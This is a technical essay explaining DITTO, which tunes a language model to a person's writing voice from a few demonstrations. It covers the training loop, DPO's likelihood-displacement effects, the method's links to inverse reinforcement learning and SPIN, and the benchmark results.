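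## How DITTO turns a few demonstrations into preference data

Preference training on a model's own drafts can't teach a phrase that never appears in them. The user can solve this by writing the preferred text themselves. Someone who has written an email they are happy with probably prefers it to whatever the model now writes for the same prompt. Each of the model's drafts can therefore serve as the rejected text in a preference pair, without the user having to read it.

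Shaikh and colleagues based their training method, DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), on this assumption. It needs fewer than ten demonstrations, each with the prompt it answers. The losing texts, which the model writes, contain no new information about the user, but they show the model's current habits, information that SFT on the same demonstrations doesn't use.

### The training loop

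DITTO starts from a chat model, which in the experiments was Mistral 7B Instruct, and trains a LoRA adapter in five steps:

1. A short run of SFT on the demonstrations produces the initial policy, π₀.
2. The current policy writes several samples for each demonstration's prompt.
3. The software places these samples in a ranking, below the demonstrations and above all earlier samples.
4. For a set number of steps, the software draws a batch of preference pairs from the ranking and updates the policy with DPO.
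5. The process returns to step 2, and the updated policy writes the next samples.

After t rounds of updates, the ranking is:

$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_1 \succeq D_0$$

D_E is the set of demonstrations (E stands for "expert"), D_t is the set of samples that policy πₜ wrote, and ⪰ means "at least as good as". Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so an email about a film never competes with one about a seminar. Each batch has a fixed mix:

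| Share of the batch | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Demonstration | Sample from the current round |
| 20% | Demonstration | Sample from an earlier round |
| 10% | Sample from a later round | Sample from an earlier round |

The reference model stays the same throughout. In Shaikh and colleagues' pseudocode, π_ref is the model before SFT, but in their description the reference is the policy after SFT.

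### The published settings in numbers

Shaikh and colleagues stopped SFT when the training loss on a batch fell to about 1.00. If this loss is averaged per token, as is usual, the model gave the demonstrations' tokens a typical probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, so it was far from memorizing them.

For the main experiments, they used 7 demonstrations per person, 10 samples per demonstration and 40 DPO steps, with about 24 pairs in each batch. The policy wrote new samples every 10 steps. The totals below are arithmetic from these settings, not figures that the researchers report:

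- Each round produces 7 × 10 = 70 samples, so four rounds produce 280.
- Each sample forms a pair with the demonstration for its prompt, which gives 280 demonstration pairs.
- For one prompt, any two rounds offer 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of samples. Four rounds can combine in 6 ways, so seven prompts give 7 × 6 × 100 = 4,200 pairs between rounds.
- Training draws 40 × 24 = 960 pairs. About 672 of them set a demonstration against a current sample, 192 set a demonstration against an earlier sample, and 96 compare samples from two rounds.

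The split is approximate because the first round has no earlier samples, but training still uses the data unevenly. The 864 draws that include a demonstration go through the 280 available pairs about three times, while the 96 draws that compare samples from different rounds cover only about 2% of the 4,200 available pairs. The rejected texts are also far more varied than the preferred ones. Each of the seven demonstrations is the preferred text in about 123 draws, and SFT would need about 123 passes over the demonstrations to show the model each one as often.

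The researchers chose these settings by random search on one author from each of two text collections, so the settings may not suit everyone. Ten samples per demonstration was the largest number they tried. Training DITTO on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for SFT alone, and most of the extra time went into generating samples.

### What one update does

For a single pair, the DPO loss depends on how much each text's log-probability has changed since SFT. If Δ_E is the change for the demonstration and Δ_S the change for the sample, the loss with α = 0.05 is:

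$$L = -\log \sigma\big(0.05\,(\Delta_E - \Delta_S)\big)$$

At the first DPO step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. If Δ_E later exceeds Δ_S by 20, the loss falls to −log σ(1) ≈ 0.313.

A gap of 20 means that the demonstration has become about 485 million times as likely relative to the sample. This ratio builds up from small changes over many tokens. If both texts have 200 tokens and each accounts for half the gap, each token of the demonstration becomes about 5% more likely on average and each token of the sample about 5% less likely.

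Rafailov and colleagues also derived the direction in which each pair moves the model's weights:

$$-\nabla L = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_S - \Delta_E)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^E \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^S \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket pushes the demonstration's probability up and the sample's down. The factor σ(α(Δ_S − Δ_E)) sets how strongly the pair counts, and it shrinks once the pair is in the right order:

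| Δ_E − Δ_S | Loss | Strength of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

This factor matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate.

SFT has no rejected texts, so the main thing DITTO adds is training that makes such texts less likely. If a rejected sample includes "I hope this finds you well", DPO directly lowers the probability of that phrase.

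### What each part is meant to prevent

The initial SFT reduces the mismatch between the person's writing and the model's. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the same step whenever the preferred texts come from a different source than the reference model. Stopping SFT early keeps the model from memorizing the demonstrations before DPO begins. If the model's samples were identical to the preferred texts, the two terms in the bracket would cancel and the pairs would provide no training signal.

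Resampling keeps the rejected texts up to date. After ten steps, the policy may no longer describe acting as "top-notch" but may overuse the user's slang. Fresh samples contain the new fault, so later updates can reduce it. The method did much worse when Shaikh and colleagues drew all the samples at the start.

DITTO keeps training on earlier samples because training against only the latest policy's samples would make only those outputs less likely, which the researchers expected to cause overfitting. They compare reusing earlier samples to replay in reinforcement learning, where a program keeps training on stored experience from earlier in its run.

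Only the seven demonstrations can win in the demonstration pairs, so the policy could end up favoring those texts and little else. The pairs between rounds counter this by ranking later samples above earlier ones, which gives some credit to text the user didn't write. A sample from the first round can lose to the demonstration and to samples from three later rounds, while one from the last round can lose only to the demonstration, so training penalizes early samples the most.

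The fixed reference model limits how far the policy can drift in total. If the reference moved to the latest policy after every round, the penalty would cover only the change since that round, and small changes could add up. The limit is loose, though, because with α = 0.05 one extra point of reward multiplies a text's relative probability by 485 million.

### When a pair teaches the wrong lesson

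DITTO's ranking assumes that a person's texts are better than the model's on average. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that an individual sample can still be as good as the demonstration. If the model writes an email that the user would gladly have sent, training still treats it as the rejected text. The strength factor doesn't correct for this, because it depends on how the two probabilities have changed, not on the quality of the texts.

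The damage is probably smaller than it sounds, because features that the two texts share largely cancel out. If both emails open with the same words, training raises and lowers the probability of those words by equal amounts. The differences between the texts are mainly what affect training, and when the voice is already right, most of them concern content.

Content can also be mistaken for style when the sample is poor. The participant's email about *Tenet*, for example, differs from a typical draft in both film and voice, and DPO makes both more likely. Using several drafts helps to separate the two. Ten drafts may discuss several films but repeat the same stock praise, so DPO pushes down the praise more consistently than any one film. The preferred text is the same email each time, so, as with SFT, only demonstrations on other subjects can show that the film is incidental. More detailed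 prompts should help too. If the prompt names the film and the main points, both texts will cover them and differ mostly in wording.

The order of the rounds can also be wrong. Each round usually improved on the last in Shaikh and colleagues' experiments, but they don't guarantee this, and one test showed a slight dip at the second round. After a dip, the pairs between rounds reward the worse text. Some of these pairs are wrong even when the policy is improving. If a later sample is better than an earlier one 60% of the time, about 38 of the 96 pairs are in the wrong order. The harm is limited because pairs between rounds make up only 10% of each batch.

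### How DPO can make the demonstrations less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between Δ_E and Δ_S, so it can fall while the preferred text becomes less likely. These three outcomes all have a gap of 20 and a loss of 0.313:

| Change in the demonstration's log-probability | Change in the sample's log-probability |
|---|---|
| +10 | −10 |
| 0 | −20 |
| −30 | −50 |

In the last case, the demonstration is about 10 trillion times less likely than it was after SFT. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is common. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small early model from OpenAI, on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 passes. The average log-probability of the preferred texts fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected texts fell from −259 to −437. The gap between them widened from 12 to 129, so the training was a success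 by DPO's standard. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both averages fell on test data too.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarizes several competing explanations, including similarity between the two texts in a pair, earlier SFT, limited model capacity and interference between training examples. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues ran the most informative test, removing most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely. The model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No".

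For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors that the model computes at each token. If H_E is the sum of these vectors over the preferred text and H_S is the sum over the rejected text, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_E \cdot H_S - \lVert H_E \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by this score and trained on subsets from different parts of the ranking. The preferred texts lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, but became more likely in the lowest-scoring subset. The number of edits needed to turn one text in a pair into the other didn't predict the effect.

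Length affects the score because hidden vectors mostly point in similar directions. In the extreme case where every token has the same unit vector, a 100-token demonstration paired with a 200-token sample scores 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. Swapping the lengths gives 200 × 100 − 200² = −20,000. Displacement may therefore be more likely for people who write short emails, since a chat model's drafts tend to be longer than theirs. The initial SFT should reduce this gap in length by shortening the samples.

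*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected texts also lowers the probability of preferred ones. A model scores every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. A training step that makes one token less likely lowers its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the others gains the most.

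Suppose that a sample has already diverged from the demonstration and the model must choose a sign-off. For simplicity, each sign-off is one token, and the table shows the result of one large step:

| Sign-off | Before | After rejecting the rare one | After rejecting the stock one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 80% | 90% | 74% |
| The user's own | 15% | 9% | 20% |
| Rare | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Rejecting the rare sign-off reduces the probability of the user's own sign-off by about 40% and makes the stock sign-off more likely. Rejecting the stock sign-off has the opposite effect. This suggests another reason to resample, because fresh samples are mostly what the model now tends to write. Samples from earlier rounds become less likely as training proceeds, and lowering their probability further may raise the probability of whatever is currently most likely.

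The initial SFT may add to the problem. Averaged over the reference model's own outputs, the change in log-probability is the negative of a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and can only be negative afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0$$

On this basis, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, expect DPO to lower the probability of preferred texts that the reference model has already learned through SFT. DITTO's reference model has learned the demonstrations this way. But the formula applies to typical outputs of the reference model, and after such a short SFT run the demonstrations are probably less typical than the model's own samples, so the samples could account for most of the fall in probability.

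### How much displacement matters for voice

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to texts that are just as good, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. Some displacement could even be useful for personal writing if it moves probability from an old email to new ones in the same voice, since the user doesn't want the model to repeat the old email. DPO often harms performance in mathematics, where few answers are correct, whereas many different emails could sound like the same person.

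The probability could go back to the default voice or to broken text. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO provides no signal about a text that never appears in a pair, so a single round doesn't control where the probability goes. DITTO's next round partly checks for this, because a bad kind of text that has become common will probably appear among the 70 new samples and be ranked below the demonstrations. The final round doesn't get this check because no round follows it.

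Longer training increases the danger. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B to summarize Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely during the first pass over the data, 99.63% continued to become less likely in all three later passes. The trained model's win rate against its starting point was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Shaikh and colleagues also saw performance decline after more than six rounds, which they attribute to overfitting, though displacement could have contributed.

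Pipano and colleagues propose a loss that raises the effective α for a text as its probability falls, so α doubles when the probability halves. With this loss, the win rate stayed at about 51% through four passes, and only 4.21% of the summaries whose probability fell in the first pass kept losing probability. Preferred summaries still became less likely overall, and after one pass the results were no better than DPO's.

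Another remedy is to add to the DPO loss an SFT term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred text. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the decline was largely suppressed with such a term, but didn't test the same setup without it. With only seven demonstrations, the term would also encourage the memorization that early stopping is meant to prevent.

Removing the most similar pairs may suit DITTO better. Razin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 chat model to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both texts were often refusals, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. In DITTO, a milder filter could remove some of the samples that are already as good as the demonstration. Nobody appears to have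 tried this. Shaikh and colleagues don't report how the demonstrations' probabilities changed during training, so it isn't clear how much displacement DITTO causes.

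## Why demonstrations can stand in for preference judgments

When a person gives DITTO an email they wrote, the method infers that they prefer it to the model's drafts. Robotics researchers have long made similar inferences in imitation learning, which trains a policy on examples of someone performing a task. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to repeat what the person did in each situation. SFT is behavioral cloning applied to text. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behavior, then trains a policy on it.

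### Inferring a reward from behavior

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to infer what drivers want from a route. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and looked for the weights on these counts that best explained the drivers' choices. This problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero for every route makes all routes equally good, so no choice of route could contradict it. The researchers resolved the ambiguity by assuming that drivers choose better routes more often, but not always:

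$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\text{reward}(\text{route})}$$

A route with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The formula allows for an occasional wrong turn, and an all-zero reward no longer fits well if drivers favor some routes over others. The formula is also the exact solution from the first section, with α = 1 and a reference model that gives every route the same probability.

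To fit the weights, the software compares the drivers' routes with those that the current weights predict. If drivers use the interstate more than predicted, its weight rises. DITTO likewise compares demonstrations with the model's own samples. On unseen trips, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance drivers travelled, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

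Many methods of this kind had to rerun reinforcement learning after every change to the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoided this by training two networks in alternation. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, the policy matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But on a simpler reaching task, behavioral cloning needed fewer examples.

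Ho and Ermon also proved that inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted reward function produces a policy that reproduces the expert's behavior exactly. A language model trained this way on as few as seven emails would write only those seven emails, so any such method needs a way to prevent this.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced the idea of ranking a model's own outputs. Brown, Goo and Niekum cloned a demonstrator's policy and added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. More noise makes performance worse, so they could rank the results by noise level without a human judge. A reward learned from this ranking favors whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases and is unaffected by whatever is equally common at every level. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, policies trained on such rewards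 could clearly outperform the demonstrator.

Rankings help because each comparison rules out some reward functions. Brown and colleagues show that seven random comparisons would be enough to eliminate 99% of them, although they note that nobody can draw truly random comparisons in practice. They rank by noise level, whereas DITTO ranks by training round. This is riskier because noise almost always makes a policy worse, but another round of training doesn't always make it better.

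### From a two-player problem to the DPO loss

Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO from a problem with two players, a reward learner and a policy. The reward learner looks for a function r that scores preferred texts above rejected ones. The policy maximizes J, the reward minus the KL penalty. The set of comparisons, written D^π, depends on the policy because the policy writes the rejected texts:

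$$\min_r\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^w,\,y^l)\sim D^{\pi}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)\Big]\quad\text{where } \pi \text{ maximizes } J \text{ for this } r$$

Solving this directly would require training a new policy for every candidate reward. Four steps avoid that:

1. The exact solution gives the best policy for any reward: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = α log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x).
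3. The loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both include α log Z(x), so it cancels. Computing Z(x) would have meant summing over every possible text.
4. Substituting the remaining terms for the rewards turns the search for a reward into a search for a policy. The result is the DPO loss from the first section, averaged over the comparisons in D^π.

The earlier example of two email greetings shows the cancellation in numbers. The blunt greeting earned one point more than the stock one, and α was 0.2:

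| Greeting | Reference model | Best policy | α log(π/π_ref) | After adding α log Z = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90% | 5.7% | −0.55 | 0 |
| Blunt | 10% | 94.3% | 0.45 | 1 |

The greetings differ by one point in both of the last two columns, so the loss doesn't need Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution also doesn't rule out any relevant reward. Under mild assumptions, each reward function has a policy that represents it in this way, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

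In ordinary DPO, the comparisons are a fixed set of human judgments, while in DITTO they change with the policy. The derivation also allows other algorithms. For example, a developer could keep a separate reward model and improve the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

### What beating the demonstrator would require

Cloning can at best match the person it copies. Shaikh and colleagues adapt a theorem by Brown and colleagues to show that DITTO could do better. Their lemma states that the trained policy, π̂, earns a higher average reward than the demonstrations if:

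$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}_{D_E}[r] \;>\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

- J(π*) is the highest value that any policy can achieve on the penalized objective.
- The average of r over D_E is the demonstrations' average reward.
- α KL(π̂ ‖ π*) measures how far training fell short of the best policy.
- α KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) is the penalty that π̂ pays for differing from the reference model. The objective includes this penalty but the average reward doesn't, so the lemma subtracts it.

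The proof writes J(π̂) in two ways. By definition, it is the average reward of π̂ minus α KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). Substituting the reward from step 2 into the objective shows that it also equals J(π*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Setting these equal gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Requiring the right side to exceed the demonstrations' average reward, and rearranging, gives the lemma.

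Suppose a trained model uses the blunt greeting 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Its user prefers that greeting but is often in a hurry and leaves the stock greeting in 30% of emails, for an average reward of 0.7. The left side of the condition is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15, and the right side is 0.02 − 0.27 = −0.25, so the condition holds.

The condition had to hold, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. Every step of the proof also works in reverse, so the condition is equivalent to the conclusion and doesn't show that DITTO's training will produce the improvement. Brown and colleagues' original theorem is more informative, because it requires the demonstrator to fall short of the best possible performance by more than the combined effect of errors in the learned reward and in the policy trained on it.

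A user can't check either condition, because both depend on the true reward, which exists only as the user's own taste, and on the best policy for that reward, which nobody has. Software could estimate only one term in the lemma, the distance between the trained model and the reference model.

The lemma also conflicts with DITTO's starting assumption. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert policy as the one with the highest expected reward. If the demonstrations come from such a policy, no model can achieve a higher expected reward on the same prompts. The lemma is useful only when the user's texts fall short of what the user wants.

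### What "better" could mean for a voice

An Atari game has a score, so a program can clearly outplay the person it learned from. It is less clear how a model could sound more like someone than they do themselves. The most sensible interpretation is that the model writes as that person does at their best. The hurried user above dislikes the stock greeting, so a model that used it less often than they do would be closer to what they intended.

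The same push could produce a caricature. If someone opens 60% of their emails bluntly, a faithful model does so 60% of the time, while a model that maximizes a reward for bluntness does so every time. Similarly, in Sawant's blog study, posts written from a style profile matched more of the listed traits than the bloggers' own posts did. Ziebart and colleagues' formula allows variation because it treats behavior as a sample from many acceptable choices, but a small α removes much of that variation.

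The reward could also represent what the user would most like to send. An email with a higher reward might then be clearer or more tactful than the user's own, but less recognizable as theirs. The same mathematics applies to this reward, so a proof that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator doesn't show that it can make an email sound more like the user.

### Whether a demonstration deserves to win

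People don't always write what they would most like to read. Brown and colleagues point out that someone can be good at a task but bad at demonstrating it, for example when guiding a robot arm by hand. An edited draft may only show when the user stopped editing. Baumler and colleagues' participants were satisfied with texts that were still, by LUAR's measure, closer to AI writing than to their own.

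For this training, the user's text only has to be better than the model's drafts on average. We can safely assume this about voice as long as the drafts are in the model's default voice. The assumption is less safe if the user also cares about clarity or accuracy, and it weakens as models improve.

Shaikh and colleagues justify training on single pairs, some of which will be wrong, with Jensen's inequality, which relates the loss on averages to the average loss. If πʷ is the better policy on average and πˡ is the worse one, then for any reward function:

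$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^w}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^l}[r]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y^w\sim\pi^w,\;y^l\sim\pi^l}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(y^w)-r(y^l)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the loss for ranking the two policies by their average rewards, and the right side is the loss that DITTO minimizes. A reward function that fits the individual pairs well must therefore also fit the ranking by average reward.

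The bound can be loose. Suppose a demonstration has a reward of 1, and half of the model's drafts have a reward of 2 and the other half −2. The average gap between the demonstration and a draft is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The individual gaps are −1 and 3, and their average loss is 0.68. In half of the pairs, the rejected draft has a higher reward than the demonstration. The bound justifies using single pairs to learn which policy is better on average, but some training is still wasted on wrongly ordered pairs, and the waste grows as the drafts vary more in quality.

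### SPIN and the moving reference model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) arrived at almost the same loss for a different purpose in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, improves a general chat model that has already learned all it can from SFT. It treats the example answers as preferred to the model's own, and uses 50,000 prompts instead of seven. After each round, the latest model becomes both the reference model and the source of new samples.

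This works in principle when examples are plentiful. Chen and colleagues prove that a model that matches the distribution of the examples, π_E, has no reason to change. If a round trains until the loss can't fall any further, the next model is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and they write λ for α. Suppose that the blunt greeting opens 50% of the examples but only 10% of the model's emails:

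| α | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |

With α = 0.5, full rounds overshoot and then swing back, which fits Chen and colleagues' advice to increase α as the model approaches its target.

DITTO's fixed reference model changes where training would settle. Applying the same algebra to pairs of demonstrations and current samples gives a blend of the person's distribution and the reference model's:

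$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}\;\pi_E(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.05, the exponents are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the blunt greeting would settle at 47% instead of 50%. With unlimited examples, the fixed reference would therefore change the result very little.

With seven demonstrations, a model trained for long enough can end up reciting them whether the reference model is fixed or moving, but this happens sooner with a moving reference. A moving reference resets every pair's strength to 0.5 at the start of each round, so the push toward the same seven texts never fades, whereas with a fixed reference it does. Shaikh and colleagues also suspect that moving the reference model causes overfitting.

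Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the example answers limit how good SPIN can get. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that DITTO surpasses the demonstrator, since the two methods' losses are so similar. The blend formula supports the limit, because pairs that include a demonstration move the model toward the person's distribution and no further. If DITTO does surpass its user, the more likely cause is the pairs that compare outputs from different rounds, since they reward the model for continuing a trend, as Brown and colleagues' noise levels do.

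Chen and colleagues call SPIN's target examples human-annotated, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models. A model that matched them would adopt another chatbot's default voice.

### Learning rewards from ordinary example answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) return to inverse reinforcement learning in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the example answers most likely, and show that SPIN is a special case of one of their algorithms. In their illustration, a model starts by giving three answers equal probability, and the data contains only the third. SFT eventually raises that answer's probability to 100%. Inverse reinforcement learning, with rewards limited to the range 0 to R, raises it to e^(R/α)/(2 + e^(R/α)), which is 58% when R equals α.

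The limit on the reward is what keeps the other answers alive. Without it, the method would reduce to SFT. Each update raises the log-probability of an example and lowers that of a fresh sample, but the second effect averages out to nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering every text's probability in proportion to how often the text occurs leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) makes the related argument that ordinary SFT is already a special case of learning an implicit reward, though without the KL term.

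DITTO's first DPO step, when every pair has equal strength and the samples are fresh, also moves the model in the same direction as SFT on average. The rejected texts start to matter afterwards, because pairs then differ in strength, each set of samples stays in use for ten steps, and some pairs contain samples from earlier rounds. The case for DITTO over SFT depends more on these practical details than on the idea of learning a reward.

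Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that such details can matter. They trained models on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's comparison data. On unseen pairs, their methods gave the preferred answers higher probability than the rejected ones, while SFT gave the rejected answers higher probability. The effect on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was modest, with a 7-billion-parameter model's average rising from 59.48 to 61.03 at best. None of these benchmarks measures style.

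Text suits this approach because new attempts are easy to generate. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) observes that developers can't consult a human judge throughout training, but can always have the model generate another response. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adds that collecting preferences can mean showing private data to annotators, which is a concern with personal email. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) credits Sun and van der Schaar with showing that a classifier trained on demonstrations can choose the best of several drafts.

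The latest work, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026), keeps the judge as a separate model. The judge is a language model trained to estimate the probability that an answer came from a reference set, and that probability is the only reward used to train a second model. Given the titles of grant proposals, the second model wrote abstracts that scientists found harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading commercial models.

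Bou and colleagues discuss the risk that the judge will rely on length, formatting and word choice instead of what makes an answer good, but those features are much of what a model needs to learn to imitate a voice. However, when their reference set contained only biomedical abstracts, the model learned to write about biomedicine, although its prompt named no field. A judge trained on one person's emails would probably reward that person's usual subjects as well as their style, and with only seven emails it could memorize them.

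## What the DITTO experiments found

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on existing texts by 20 people, with GPT-4 as the judge, and on new emails by 16 people who judged the results themselves. DITTO won more comparisons than any other method in both tests. Its lead over SFT on the same small model is moderate and fairly consistent. It is less certain that DITTO beats a well-prompted commercial model, and in a later comparison with newer models, DITTO mostly lost.

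### The benchmark

The texts came from two collections that researchers use to study authorship. CMCC contains writing by 21 students on six controversial topics, such as whether the Catholic Church should adapt to modern life, and CCAT contains Reuters news articles. Shaikh and colleagues picked ten authors at random from each collection and used 12 texts per author, seven for training and the rest for choosing settings and testing.

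The researchers compared seven methods for each author. SFT, SPIN and DITTO all trained Mistral 7B Instruct on the author's seven texts. The other four methods prompted either Mistral or GPT-4, with the seven texts in the prompt (few-shot) or without them (zero-shot). The researchers then gave GPT-4 one of the author's real texts and two generated ones, and asked which generated text was more similar to the real one. They ran each comparison in both orders, in case GPT-4 favored whichever text came first.

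| Method | Win rate, students' writing | Win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Few-shot Mistral | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Zero-shot Mistral | 27.3% | 18.1% |

Each win rate is an average over the other six methods, so every column averages 50%. A method can score well by beating weak opponents, so DITTO's 71.7% doesn't mean it beat SFT that often. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all seven averages gives rough estimates of head-to-head win rates. DITTO would beat SFT about 64% of the time on students' writing and 61% on news. It would beat few-shot GPT-4 about 58% of the time on students' writing and 80% on news.

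In the published abstract, Shaikh and colleagues report an average advantage of 19 percentage points for DITTO, but this figure includes comparisons with weaker methods. In the paper's table, DITTO leads SFT by 14.9 points on students' writing and 8.6 points on news. Some of the leads stated in the text don't match the table. For example, one passage puts the lead over SPIN at 9.3 points, but the table gives about 20 points on both collections.

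### Where the lead comes from

SFT's win rate varied widely between students, from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. For two of the ten students, SFT did worse than Mistral with no writing samples, and those two students account for about 56% of DITTO's lead over SFT on this collection. DITTO's main advantage may therefore be reliability. Training on seven texts sometimes gives very poor results, and DITTO's later rounds can reduce the faults that the initial SFT introduced.

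DITTO outscored few-shot GPT-4 by 7.8 points on students' writing, but the difference was not statistically significant. DITTO did better than GPT-4 for seven of the ten students, though one student accounted for more than 40% of the difference. GPT-4 was the best method for three students, and few-shot Mistral was the best for one.

On news, DITTO beat every other method for nine of the ten journalists, and its lead over few-shot GPT-4 grew to 28.8 points. The task format may have helped. Each prompt gave the opening sentence of the real article and asked for the rest, so every method had a sample of the journalist's wording to continue. But a model trained on seven of that journalist's articles had already been trained on this kind of continuation.

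### How far to trust GPT-4's verdicts

Shaikh and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by giving it pairs of texts on the same topic by two students, one of them the target author. GPT-4 picked the target author's text in 81.8% of 950 comparisons. If its mistakes are random, they make methods look closer in quality than they are. A method that should win 75% of its comparisons would win only about 66%.

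Consistent bias in the judge is a bigger concern. Shaikh and colleagues avoided the Turbo versions of GPT-4 as judges because those versions favored their own outputs more. The version they used still chose the author's real text over zero-shot GPT-4's in 98.8% of comparisons, so it didn't simply favor its own outputs. Any remaining bias would probably have helped few-shot GPT-4 more than DITTO. Its effect on the comparison between DITTO and SFT is harder to predict, since both used the same Mistral model.

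The judge also had little evidence to work with, because it saw only one real text. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check with GPT-4o, which was 78.1% accurate on students' writing with one example and 89.5% accurate with five. Three human readers who saw five examples were right 85.4% of the time, so replacing the judge with strangers would not have made the verdicts more accurate.

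A judge of style can also reward a text that is factually wrong. In an article about two troubled Japanese banks in the 1990s, DITTO's version quoted "Finance Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto", who was the prime minister. The prompt contained only one sentence of the article, so every method had to invent the rest. A user who asks for an email would normally supply the facts, and the benchmark doesn't test whether DITTO would stick to them.

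### Sixteen people and their own emails

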